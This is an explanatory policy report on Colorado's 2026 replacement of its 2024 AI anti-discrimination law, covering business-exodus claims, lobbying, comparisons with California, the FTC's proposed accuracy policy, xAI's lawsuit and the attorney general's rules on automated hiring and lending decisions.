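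The argument is stronger for a startup that makes such a tool. The exemption for small deployers would not have covered its duties as a developer, and it would have had to document its tests for discrimination before it had much revenue. Rodriguez said startups and their investors were the main opponents of the assessments, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told the same reporter that she sympathized with small companies but thought dropping the assessments was the wrong choice. The assessments "might be burdensome, but that doesn't mean they're not good", she said.

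### Whether the law drove companies away

Frizell did not name the companies she said the 2024 law had driven out. The Sum & Substance's *2026 Colorado legislative analysis* (2026) also says AI companies had been delaying investments or leaving, but does not name any in that passage.

Supporters name one company, Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. It announced in February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Common Sense Institute estimated the loss at over 700 jobs and $106 million in state GDP, according to The Center Square (2026). The Sum & Substance has attributed the move to the 2024 law, but CBS News' *Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries* (2026) reported that the company gave no details and did not respond to CBS's questions.

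Some evidence suggests that the law worried Palantir. Its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 mentioned Colorado's AI rules and warned that compliance "may be difficult, onerous, and costly", according to The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026). But public companies list many risks in these reports, and listing one does not show that it caused a particular decision.

Moving would not have freed Palantir from the law either. Both statutes apply to companies that do business in Colorado, wherever they have their headquarters. If Palantir sold a high-risk system from Miami to a Denver hospital, it would have had the same duties as before the move. The law could still have influenced the move if executives saw it as a sign of how Colorado would treat technology companies in the future.

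The Colorado Chamber Foundation has compiled a longer list of 98 companies, with 13,607 jobs, that have left the state or chosen other places since 2019. According to the Steamboat Pilot's *Nearly 100 Colorado businesses have left or scaled back operations since 2019*, 54.5 percent left entirely, 33.3 percent kept some presence, and Colorado failed to attract the other 12 percent. Only 27 of the losses happened in 2025, the first full year after Polis signed the AI law, and the law can't explain those between 2019 and 2023.

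The Colorado Sun checked some of the entries and found that not all were simple departures from Colorado. Leprino Foods, a Denver cheesemaker, had closed a plant in California and moved production to Texas. Meyer Burger, a European manufacturer, dropped its plans for a solar-cell factory in Colorado Springs after a major customer went bankrupt. Neither case appeared to be connected to AI regulation.

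Companies often don't disclose why they relocate, according to the foundation's summary in The Gazette (2026), which mentions business climate, taxes, regulation and the supply of talent. This makes it hard to prove or rule out that the AI law drove companies away. In a Chamber poll, 34 percent of businesses said they were unlikely to invest in Colorado, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The increase could reflect the AI law, housing costs, other regulations or a weak economy, as the state lost 11,700 jobs in 2025.

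The state's economic development office responded to the list by saying that 160 companies that chose Colorado under its main tax incentive since 2019 were projected to create nearly 43,000 jobs. The office has reasons to present the state favorably. In April 2026, Polis signed an open letter from more than 230 business and technology leaders that said investors saw Colorado as "less predictable and less competitive". But he also told The Wall Street Journal that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving, according to PYMNTS.

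The evidence supports a weaker claim than Frizell's. Many executives and investors disliked the 2024 law, and at least one large company listed it as a business risk before moving its headquarters. None of these reports documents a company that left because of it.

### Whether existing discrimination law is enough

Some supporters also argue that Colorado does not need special rules against discrimination by AI because discrimination is already illegal. One bill in the August 2025 special session would have repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with "technology-neutral anti-discrimination" language, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. The Colorado Hospital Association made a related argument for the 2026 bill, that health care rules already protect patients "regardless of the technology used" (The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial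 intelligence* (2026)).

This argument conflicts with another objection to the 2024 law. The Reason Foundation complained that the law went beyond existing rules by covering unequal results that nobody intended, whereas people who sue for discrimination in Colorado must usually prove intent. If that is right, existing state law doesn't fully replace what Colorado repealed. For example, the hiring tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment may put people who have been ill at a disadvantage without its makers ever having thought about illness. Federal employment law allows some claims over unintended effects, so the rejected applicant might still have a case, but she could bring it only after being turned down.

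Rodriguez told the Chamber's podcast that the liability provisions would encourage companies to make sure their products were harmless before selling them, according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026).

Goodwin's lawyers make a legal version of this argument. They expect that the ban on shifting liability by contract may lead companies to voluntarily adopt the measures that the legislature removed. They also note that other laws, including the Colorado Privacy Act, may still require an assessment. The privacy act would do little for the dispatcher applicant, however, because it largely excludes workplace decisions.

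The 2024 law offered a more definite reward for testing. In any enforcement case, a deployer that had run the required program and completed its assessments would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption. Rodriguez mentioned this protection when he explained why he had wanted to keep the assessments. The 2026 law has no such presumption. Good records may help a vendor persuade a court that its customer was mostly at fault, but the vendor can't know in advance how much they will help. The incentive to test is also weak where a lawsuit is unlikely, and few rejected applicants will know enough to sue.

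### Whether companies can comply with the new duties

Peetz said business groups had focused on one question: "Are the disclosures something we can comply with?" She thought the disclosures were manageable for companies of all sizes. There is good reason to agree, since many companies already send similar notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law to which Goodwin compares the new duties.

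The freight company could comply cheaply by writing one description of its screening tool and one explanation of applicants' rights, then sending the same email to all 360 people whose résumés nobody read. The email doesn't have to mention anything about the individual applicant, which keeps the cost down but also makes the notice less useful. If the company had to tell each person that the tool had found no employment since 2021, or had taken off points for a gap, it would need that information from its vendor for every applicant.

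Jim Samuel, a professor at Rutgers University, defended the bill's emphasis on transparency because he thinks bias is inevitable in data that people produce. He told the Miami Herald that if a lender rejected his application, "I need to have an explanation for why." The 2026 law doesn't expressly require such an explanation, so his argument supports stronger disclosure than the legislature enacted.

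Human review will probably cost more than notices. In 2025, business leaders called the appeals in the 2024 law untenable. Some critics said the law could have required appeals to both the developer and the deployer, although its text gave that duty only to deployers. The "commercially reasonable" condition in the 2026 law limits how often companies must provide a review.

Supporters still had complaints about the disclosures. Andrew Wood of TechNet told senators that explaining the sources and types of data behind a decision could reveal proprietary information. He asked them to require disclosure of only the categories of information about the person. The sponsors did not narrow the final law in that way.

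### How supporters and lobbyists made the deal

The main objection to the process is that wealthy companies wore lawmakers down. Woodruff reported that Rodriguez, without giving a total, told the Senate committee that the money spent on the issue could have built the Capitol a new wing, or "our own ballroom".

State records show how many lobbyists worked on an earlier bill. Axios Denver counted more than 100 companies and organizations that hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's proposal in the August 2025 special session. *The big winner of the special session?*, a newspaper column (Bzdek, 2025), attributes all 150 to the technology industry and points out that they outnumbered the 100 legislators. But the clients in the Axios count also included health care companies. The count describes a session nine months before the 2026 law passed. It shows that many organizations cared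 about the outcome, but not how much they spent or which changes resulted from their lobbying.

Lobbyists' opposition did end a deal that August, within half a day of lawmakers announcing it, according to the Miami Herald. Polis then replaced public negotiation with the work group, which he had convened on the Chamber's recommendation and whose meetings were not fully public. He was not neutral, since he had called for a moratorium on state AI laws and cofounded Techstars, which invests in startups.

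The work group's agreement also limited what elected lawmakers could do. Rodriguez privately tried to restore the impact assessments but gave up because restoring them might have broken the agreement. Members of the group repeatedly asked legislators to leave the bill alone, and Rodriguez said it was "98%" based on their draft. As a result, the legislature never openly debated and voted on whether to keep assessments in some form.

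Supporters reply that public negotiation had already failed three times in 2025, and that the private group represented more than technology companies. It met over six months and included unions and consumer groups, all of which signed off on the draft. Berrick Abramson, who facilitated the talks, said every substantive part of the draft was "a significant compromise".

The committee's records support the claim that a mix of groups backed the bill. Of the 23 witnesses on May 5, 12 supported the bill, ten asked to amend it, Abramson was neutral, and nobody opposed it. The supporters included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the state's largest teachers' union. The witnesses asking for amendments were also a mix, including the Chamber, a credit-data trade group, labor organizers and Consumer Reports.

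This is good evidence that the bill was not simply what industry wanted, but weaker evidence that consumer groups thought it was a good law, because they had to compare it with their realistic alternatives. By May a court had suspended enforcement of the 2024 law, and the governor wanted to replace it. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO said the bill "may be the best we can do right now" but should not be a model for other states.

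The near-unanimous votes have the same limitation. Mabrey voted yes despite his objections. He told the House that politicians across the country avoided regulating AI because they feared big technology donors would campaign against them, but said he was not accusing anyone in the room. Republicans cast all the votes against the bill.

### How Colorado compares with California and Connecticut

Some analysts disagree that the new law is a retreat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Mintz, emphasizes that the law covers more kinds of technology than the old one. By contrast, the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the repeal as part of a national trend toward narrower AI laws, but adds that Colorado's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) are still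 broader than those of comparable states.

California is the closest comparison. Its ADMT regulations, issued under the California Consumer Privacy Act, take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's duties. The table draws on comparisons by Zweifel-Keegan and DLA Piper.

| | Colorado's 2026 law | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organizations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with about $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data |
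| Role of the system | A more than trivial factor that affects the outcome | Must substantially replace human decision-making |
| Fields covered | Education, jobs, housing, finance, health care, insurance and essential government services | The first five |
| Notice before use | That the organization uses ADMT, and how to learn more | Also how the system works, which data affects it, and how to opt out |
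| Explanation | The system's role; on request, details of the system and its data | On request, how the system processed the person's data, what it produced and how the business used the result |
| Opt-out | None | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal or another exception applies |
| Human review | After an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | One way for a business to avoid offering the opt-out |
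| Duties of software vendors | Must document their systems for customers | No equivalent |

Suppose the freight company were in Sacramento and earned enough revenue to fall under the California rules. No one read the résumé of the applicant who ranked 312th, so the tool probably replaced human judgment. She could ask how the tool had processed her information and what result it had produced. The answer might show that the tool had recorded her last job as ending in 2021, a detail that a Colorado letter could leave out. But she might not be able to opt out, because California exempts hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

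California's rules would not apply if a trained recruiter reviewed every résumé along with its score and had authority to ignore the score. Colorado's law would still apply if the score affected the recruiter's choice. Colorado's law therefore protects people in more situations, but California requires a fuller explanation for the people its rules protect. California's privacy regulations also require businesses to assess the risks of using ADMT for significant decisions, a duty similar to the one Colorado dropped.

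"Refines" describes the changes to individual rights better than the changes to the duties to prevent harm. Colorado extended its law to simpler software and to people outside the state, and wrote a better definition of human review. Goodwin adds that the new law covers more financial and health care organizations. That is true of banks, but health care providers now owe patients less than they probably would have under the 2024 law. PYMNTS reports Mintz's view that the new framework requires organizations to assess potential harms. The statute contains no such requirement, and the removal of that requirement from the 2024 law is the main reason to call the new law a retreat.

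Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun after the final vote that Colorado was "still the only state in the country to pass this legislation". That is true if he meant a statute that gives people these rights in all seven fields, since California acted through an agency's regulations. He made a broader claim at the May 5 hearing, saying Colorado would be the only state to require notices when AI makes consequential decisions. But California also requires them, and Illinois changed its human rights law to prohibit discrimination through AI in employment and require notice of its use.

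Connecticut's legislature passed a law against AI bias in 2026, shortly before Colorado's final vote. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, described the state laws outside Colorado as narrow, and Connecticut's is mostly about employment. Colorado's law is therefore least unusual in covering rejected job applicants. Its wider scope matters more to people refused an apartment, a loan or a public benefit.

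## Critics who say the new law still regulates too much

Lynda Zamora Wilson, a Republican from Colorado Springs, was the only one of Colorado's 35 senators to vote against the 2026 law. She also opposed the legislature's three other AI bills that session, which dealt with health insurers, psychotherapy and chatbots. Sengenberger praises her for opposing all four in his Denver Gazette column, *‘Doing something’ on AI will backfire*. He does not quote her reasons for voting against the 2026 law, so the column's arguments are his own and those of a Gazette editorial he cites.

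While most supporters compared the 2026 law with the 2024 law, Sengenberger compares it with having no special law on automated decisions, and by that standard even a short list of duties is an added burden.

### Red tape and lawsuits

The editorial called the law "wrapped in red tape" and predicted lawsuits from "an endless procession of disgruntled consumers who don't like a decision", even when a person would have decided the same way. The prediction is mostly wrong, because the law creates no right to sue over a missing letter and applicants could already sue for discrimination. The law may still lead to some extra suits, because people who learn that software ranked them have more reason to call a lawyer, and because it names software vendors as possible defendants.

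The editorial's point about human decisions is stronger. If a recruiter at the freight company read all 400 résumés and rejected 360 applicants, the law would not require the company to explain anything, but if a tool screened out the same 360 people, the company would owe each of them a letter and might owe them a review. The company would have these duties because it used software, however good the software was.

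But the software also saves the company time. Reading 360 résumés at three minutes each would take 18 hours, compared with ten hours for 30 reviews. The company would lose time if everyone asked for a review, but it could then refuse some as commercially unreasonable.

Under the new law, a company must send an explanation of its software's role after any adverse outcome that the software materially influenced, even if no one complains. Sengenberger understates this duty when he writes that companies must disclose the role of automation "if a consumer alleges AI was involved".

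He also argues that large technology companies welcome regulation because it burdens smaller competitors. His main evidence is parents' claim that Big Tech effectively wrote the chatbot bill, which is a different law. The argument has some merit for the 2026 law too, since that law has no exemption for small businesses. But the legislature dropped the impact assessments that startups had fought hardest, so a small vendor faces lower costs than under the 2024 law.

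### The case for one national law

Kyle Shannon, who runs a video startup and founded a Denver group for AI enthusiasts, thinks the 2026 law fixes many of the old one's mistakes, but he objects to states writing such laws at all. In a June 30, 2026 op-ed in The Colorado Sun, which also cited the estimate of 30,000 lost jobs, he writes that Colorado's two-year struggle convinced him that state legislatures have great difficulty regulating a technology that changes so fast. He wants Congress to write a single national framework.

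Shannon credits the new law with reducing the frequency of audits, though it requires none, and with limiting how many startups it covers, though it has no size limit. The history he recounts also supports a different conclusion, since Colorado found problems in its original law and replaced it before any company had to comply. If Congress made a similar mistake, it would affect companies in every state.

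The better argument for a national law is the cost of following many different state laws. A company that hires in both Denver and Sacramento needs two sets of notices and two tests for when the rules apply, even if each state's rules are sensible. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include xAI, says no amount of spending on compliance can solve the problem if one state's law requires what another's punishes. Colorado's and California's rules do not conflict in that way. A company could obey both by giving the fuller explanation California requires and the human review Colorado requires, though this would cost more than following a single standard.

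Congress has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has not agreed on federal rules to replace state laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a larger bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. An attempt to put the ban into a defense bill also failed. President Trump then issued an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", in December 2025.

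The order did not cancel any state law. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, explains that it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. It also called for proposed legislation to override conflicting state laws and gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs". The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law as one that could force AI models to produce false results.

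State officials of both parties have opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* describes a letter from 36 attorneys general arguing that the ban proposed for the defense bill would stop them from enforcing current laws and stop states from writing new ones. In a July 2026 comment to the FTC, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and about 20 colleagues, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, added that states had acted because Congress had not. This is a strong reply to a ban that puts nothing in place of state laws, but a weaker one to Shannon, who wants Congress to write its own protections.

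### How the FTC connects Colorado's law to deception

The FTC issued its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months after the deadline in the executive order. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to publish the proposal.

The argument begins with Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, summarizes it. The FTC says that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems give the best results the technology allows, and that consumers believe this. It cites one developer's finding that, more than 90 percent of the time, they accept AI outputs without checking them. If a company then steers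 its system toward some other goal without telling consumers, it may be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes do not count, because the company did not intend them.

The FTC adds that a company's reasons do not excuse the deception, even if it was trying to obey a state law. A state law that required companies to deceive consumers would conflict with Section 5, and the federal law would prevail.

Suppose the software company in the lending example sells its model as the most accurate predictor of who will repay. It worries that a court could hold it partly responsible if the model leads to unlawful discrimination. So, without telling the lender, it changes the model to approve more Black applicants, including some the original model correctly identified as likely to default. The lender still thinks it is using the most accurate model. In the FTC's view, the company has probably broken federal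 law, and Colorado's law gave it a reason to do so.

The 2024 law told companies to guard against discriminatory effects, so it fits this account better than the 2026 law does. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado replaced the 2024 law but says "the new version poses many of the same concerns", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The agency is concerned that, under the new law's liability provisions, an AI company may still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product, and might alter the product to protect itself.

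The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7. The comment period closed on July 31, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version.

### Whether a fairer model is a less accurate one

Many commenters dispute the assumption that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate. The attorneys general point to a genetic tool that gives less accurate results for patients who are not white, because its training data came mostly from one racial group. Better data would make the tool fairer and more accurate. Beaudet, writing for The Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the example of facial recognition, which developers must adjust so that it works equally well on Black and white faces. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination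 Laws*, by the consumer law group NCLC, also rejects the idea that removing bias deceives anyone.

Fairness and accuracy often go together, but not always. The lender's model might take off points for a recent move, even though moving doesn't predict whether people repay. If Black applicants in the area move more often, removing that penalty would improve the predictions and narrow the racial gap. But suppose the model also takes off points for high debts, which do predict default, and one group has more debt on average. Ignoring debt would narrow the gap too, but defaults might rise from four in every 100 loans to six.

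Only the change to the debt factor matches the FTC's description. The attorneys general overstate their case when they write that none of these adjustments makes a model less accurate. But discrimination law generally allows a company to defend a practice that serves a real business need, so the vendor would seldom have to drop a factor as useful as debt. A vendor might still drop it to avoid being sued, so the FTC's concern is partly valid, but nobody has shown how often this happens.

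Some critics also doubt whether anyone has been deceived. Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the proposal assumes a company made a representation, while the FTC's own policy requires the agency to find that it did. Moriarty, who advised a former FTC chair, cites the agency's *International Harvester* decision, about a company that had not warned buyers of a danger from its product's fuel. The commission refused to treat silence alone as deception because that would have expanded the concept "virtually without limits".

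### Whether federal law overrides the 2026 law

The 2026 law's liability section applies existing state discrimination laws, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, to decisions that software influences. The law does not require companies to make their models' results more equal. An employer that wrongly rejects older applicants breaks the same law whether a recruiter or a tool makes the choice. The FTC would have to explain why a discrimination law conflicts with Section 5 when an employer uses software to decide, but not when a person decides.

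Federal discrimination law creates similar pressure. The attorneys general cite a 2023 case in which a company paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that it had used software to reject applicants above a certain age. Vendors of hiring tools must consider federal law when designing them, so removing Colorado's liability provisions would remove only part of their incentive to change the tools' results.

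The FTC is right that Colorado may have increased the pressure on vendors by naming them as possible defendants. But their liability is much narrower than responsibility for whatever customers do, because the law excludes uses the vendor did not intend and covers only discrimination that is already unlawful.

Even a vendor that changes its model can avoid deceiving anyone by telling its customers about the change. The FTC accepts in principle that a company may avoid the problem with truthful statements about its model's aims, according to a passage from its proposal reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The 2026 law already requires the vendor to give the lender documentation, and the vendor could write there that it removed a factor to reduce racial disparities. The FTC wants such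 statements to be prominent and has not explained exactly what would satisfy it, but a business that licenses a scoring model is more likely to read the documentation than a consumer is to read terms of service.

This option matters because federal law overrides a state law by implication in two main situations. The first is when a company cannot obey both laws, but Moriarty points out that a company can obey both here by disclosing what it does. The second is when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. Courts have narrowed this test, and FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could still use it by arguing that state liability pushes companies toward changes that are hard to disclose fully. The FTC would need evidence that this happens, and the 2026 law's own disclosure rules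 make its case harder.

The proposal would not settle the question even if the FTC adopted it. NetChoice, which supports Trump's executive order, told the agency that a policy statement lacks the force of law and that courts would decide for themselves. A company that relied on the statement and ignored Colorado's law would have no real defense if Weiser sued. NetChoice wants the FTC to recommend a national law to Congress instead. Its criticism is more credible because its members would benefit if the FTC's theory worked.

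### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court in Colorado on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the 2024 law was due to take effect. Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* reports that the company quoted criticism of the law by Governor Polis and five other leading Colorado Democrats. One of them was Weiser, whom it was suing.

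Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four groups of constitutional claims. The table compares them with the changes Colorado made a month later.

| Claim | xAI's objection to the 2024 law | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | It compelled speech and favored some viewpoints | The duty to prevent discrimination is gone, but companies must still send notices and explanations |
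| Equal protection | It exempted AI used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" | The exemption is gone |
| Vagueness | Key terms, including "historical discrimination", were unclear | That term is gone, but lawyers still disagree about "materially influence" |
| Interstate commerce | It covered Colorado residents wherever the dealings took place | Residents are still covered, as are outsiders who seek opportunities in Colorado |

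(The objections about diversity, vagueness and residents appear in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026).)

The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on April 24. It argued in its announcement that the law violated equal protection in two ways, by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups and by excusing discrimination meant to advance diversity. NetChoice notes that the department relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments and did not argue that federal law overrode Colorado's. The case was an obvious place to use the FTC's theory if the government's lawyers had thought it was strong.

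Colorado's repeal removed the provisions behind both of the department's equal-protection arguments. xAI's objection to compelled speech is less affected, because the 2026 law consists largely of required disclosures. But courts often allow states to make businesses disclose plain facts about their services, and a letter explaining that software ranked an applicant looks like that kind of disclosure. xAI would also have to show that the new law affects it. A company that sells a general chatbot without offering it for decisions about jobs or loans may not count as a developer of covered ADMT.

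### Whether the April order suspends the 2026 law

On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement to pause the case and bar enforcement of the 2024 law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. xAI plans to file that request once the state adopts final rules. Chung did not decide whether the 2024 law was constitutional.

Accounts conflict on whether the same protection applies to the 2026 law. The state's legislative analysts wrote that the order covers legislation amending the 2024 law. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes a more limited agreement, in which the schedule for xAI's request accounts for a replacement law but the promise not to enforce applies to the 2024 law. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, similarly says the case is on hold until the state writes rules for the Colorado AI Act "or any successor legislation",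 but describes the ban on investigations as applying to the Colorado AI Act. Lowenstein Sandler (2026) says only that Weiser agreed not to enforce the original law over the summer.

The timing supports the narrower reading. When Chung signed the order, lawmakers had not yet introduced the replacement bill, and the 2024 law was due to take effect on June 30. Companies needed protection in case the legislature failed to act again. The mention of a replacement let xAI see the new rules before deciding what to challenge. But because the legislature rewrote the same part of the state code, a company could argue that the "Colorado AI Act" still exists in amended form and that the ban on enforcement continues.

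Suppose the state adopts its final rules on December 21, xAI asks for an injunction on January 15, and the court rules on April 1. Under the broad reading, Weiser could never penalize the freight company for failing to send letters before April 15. Under the narrow reading, he could act on its failure to send letters after a decision in early January, subject to the cure period.

xAI's original complaint does not challenge the 2026 law, which did not exist when the company filed it. McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement, but neither appears to have done so, and the case appears to be still on hold. Arnold & Porter advises companies to expect the new duties to apply from January 1, 2027.

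## The dispute over the attorney general's rules

If the 2026 law does apply from January 1, 2027, its protections for rejected applicants will depend heavily on rules from Attorney General Phil Weiser's office, the Colorado Department of Law. The statute requires the office to write rules on explanations after an adverse outcome and on correction and human review. Rules on everything else, including when a system "materially influences" a decision, are optional. The department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* sets out this division. The legislature left these points vague, so businesses and consumer groups had a second chance to get the law they wanted.

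### From the first draft to the adopted rules

The Colorado attorney general's office collected informal comments until July 13, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. On August 11, 2026, it published draft rules with two alternative versions of the coverage test for comment. It had promised any revision by September 23 but released one on October 6.

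At the public hearing on October 26, technology companies, banks and other industries asked Weiser to reconsider rules that might conflict with existing laws and complained about having too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, also testified. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments asking for stronger rules.

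Weiser adopted the rules on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters that quotes parts of the adopted text. Staney added on December 3 that the rules were not yet final. A Colorado agency must still file and publish a rule after adopting it. The difference between adopted and final rules could matter in xAI's lawsuit because the company's deadline for requesting an injunction runs from the adoption of final rules.

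### How much a score has to matter

The statute covers a system only if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two ways to decide what is trivial, or "de minimis".

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect on the decision is trifling or incidental. It does not become de minimis merely because other factors counted for more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not "a substantial factor", and it may not count as substantial if other information played a significantly larger role.

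Under both versions, the office would presume that a score influenced a decision if the score was about the person, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen applicants, and the decision was consistent with it. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 1, it could show that a recruiter recorded her own judgment before she could see the score. Under Standard 2, it could show that a recruiter with enough knowledge and authority analyzed substantial other information that supported the decision.

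The table applies both standards to the Denver freight company that is hiring a dispatcher with a tool that ranks résumés.

| How the recruiter uses the ranking or score | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She never reads the résumés ranked below 40th | Covered | Covered |
| The score counts for 30 percent, experience for 35 and a skills test for 35 | Covered | Unclear |
| She sees a low score, then studies the résumé and rejects the applicant | Probably covered, unless she can show that her judgment was independent | Probably not covered, if she can document her review |
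| She rejects an applicant whom the tool scored highly | No presumption | No presumption |

Standard 2 does not explain how to compare factors, so it is unclear how it applies to the score that counts for 30 percent. Experience and the skills test together count for 70 percent, which looks like a significantly larger role, but each alone counts for only 35 percent. If a court added them together, the company might not have to send any letters, even to an applicant who tied with the winner on experience and skills and lost because of the score.

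Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, concluded that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to argue that the law did not apply to them. The October draft adopted Standard 2, and the passages Staney quotes from the November text closely resemble it.

Standard 2 is hard to reconcile with the statute, because a factor that accounts for 30 percent of a decision is not trivial in the ordinary sense. Standard 2 also brings back "substantial factor", a phrase from the 2024 law that the industry group TechNet had criticized. But that law defined the phrase broadly, while the new rule uses it to exclude scores that other information outweighs.

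Industry groups wanted the test to be narrower still. In July, CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications companies, asked for a tighter threshold, closer to California's. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, supported a strengthened Standard 2. It also asked the office to recognize that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is reasonable if a person then reads every file that could end in a rejection. But at the freight company, selecting 40 résumés for the recruiter means that nobody reads the other 360.

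### The recruiter who agrees with the tool

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected to how Standard 1 would treat a decision-maker who uses separate evidence to reach the same conclusion as the tool. Crenshaw, also writing for the Chamber, made the same objection to the October draft, which had adopted Standard 2 but kept the presumption. He argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

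Suppose the freight company's recruiter reads all 400 résumés, and she and the tool each judge whether each applicant is qualified. Each is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 81 percent of cases and both wrong in 1 percent, so they will agree on 328 applicants even if the scores on her screen never influence her. If both become 95 percent accurate, they will agree on 362. Crenshaw is therefore right that agreement is weak evidence of influence, and that a better tool would trigger the presumption more often.

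But a recruiter who defers to the tool, as many participants in the University of Washington experiment did, also agrees with it. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the recruiter thought for herself, but the employer can ask her and keep her notes, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence. Spending one minute writing a note on each résumé would add just under seven hours to the 20 hours it takes to read them at three minutes each. That is a real burden, but a manageable one for a company that already reads every résumé.

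Crenshaw wanted the office to drop the requirement that the decision match the output and to ask instead whether the recruiter had reviewed other information, understood it and had authority to disagree. The adopted rules use those factors, but only to rebut the presumption. As Staney describes the text, the presumption applies if the employer reviewed the score before or during the decision. The employer can now use a decision that contradicts the score as one kind of rebuttal evidence. If Staney's description is right, the presumption covers more decisions than it did in the draft Crenshaw criticized.

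The adopted rules include an example much like his, in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it if it has evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if she hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

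The adopted text also lists a factor missing from the August version of Standard 2: whether the person had "the time reasonably necessary" to do the review. A recruiter who gets through 400 résumés an hour spends nine seconds on each, and her employer would have trouble proving that she reviewed them independently.

This protects applicants from a recruiter who only pretends to review their résumés, but less from one influenced by the score. August's Standard 2 did not require the recruiter to form a view before seeing the score. She could see that the tool ranked an applicant 312th, read the résumé with that number in mind, and write a sincere note explaining why the applicant was unsuitable. The employer might then avoid every duty to that applicant, including the letter and the human review, because the law would not cover the tool.

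Crenshaw also asked the office to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an income limit, because they exercise no discretion. The August draft had included such a tool in an example of what the law covers: software that rejects a home buyer's request for help with closing costs because her income exceeds $75,000. The October draft let companies cite a consistently applied cutoff when they rebut the presumption, but Crenshaw wanted the law not to cover such tools at all. If the software recorded $78,000 for a buyer who earns $58,000, that exclusion would leave her with no right under this law to correct the mistake, even though her actual income is under the limit.

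### Principal reasons

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* restored a duty that the legislature had removed, to give the "principal reasons" for an adverse decision, and required companies to state those reasons "with specificity". A letter that attributed the decision to the company's "internal standards or policies" would not be enough.

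The draft went further in some respects. If a score was one of the principal reasons, the letter had to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. The letter also had to explain any inference the company drew about someone, such as her likely income based on her address, and disclose any fact that led to automatic rejection.

A company that could not explain how its system influenced a decision would be breaking the law. An employer could not excuse a vague letter by saying it did not understand its vendor's model. This would address part of Samayoa's complaint in Westword that many institutions cannot explain the models they use.

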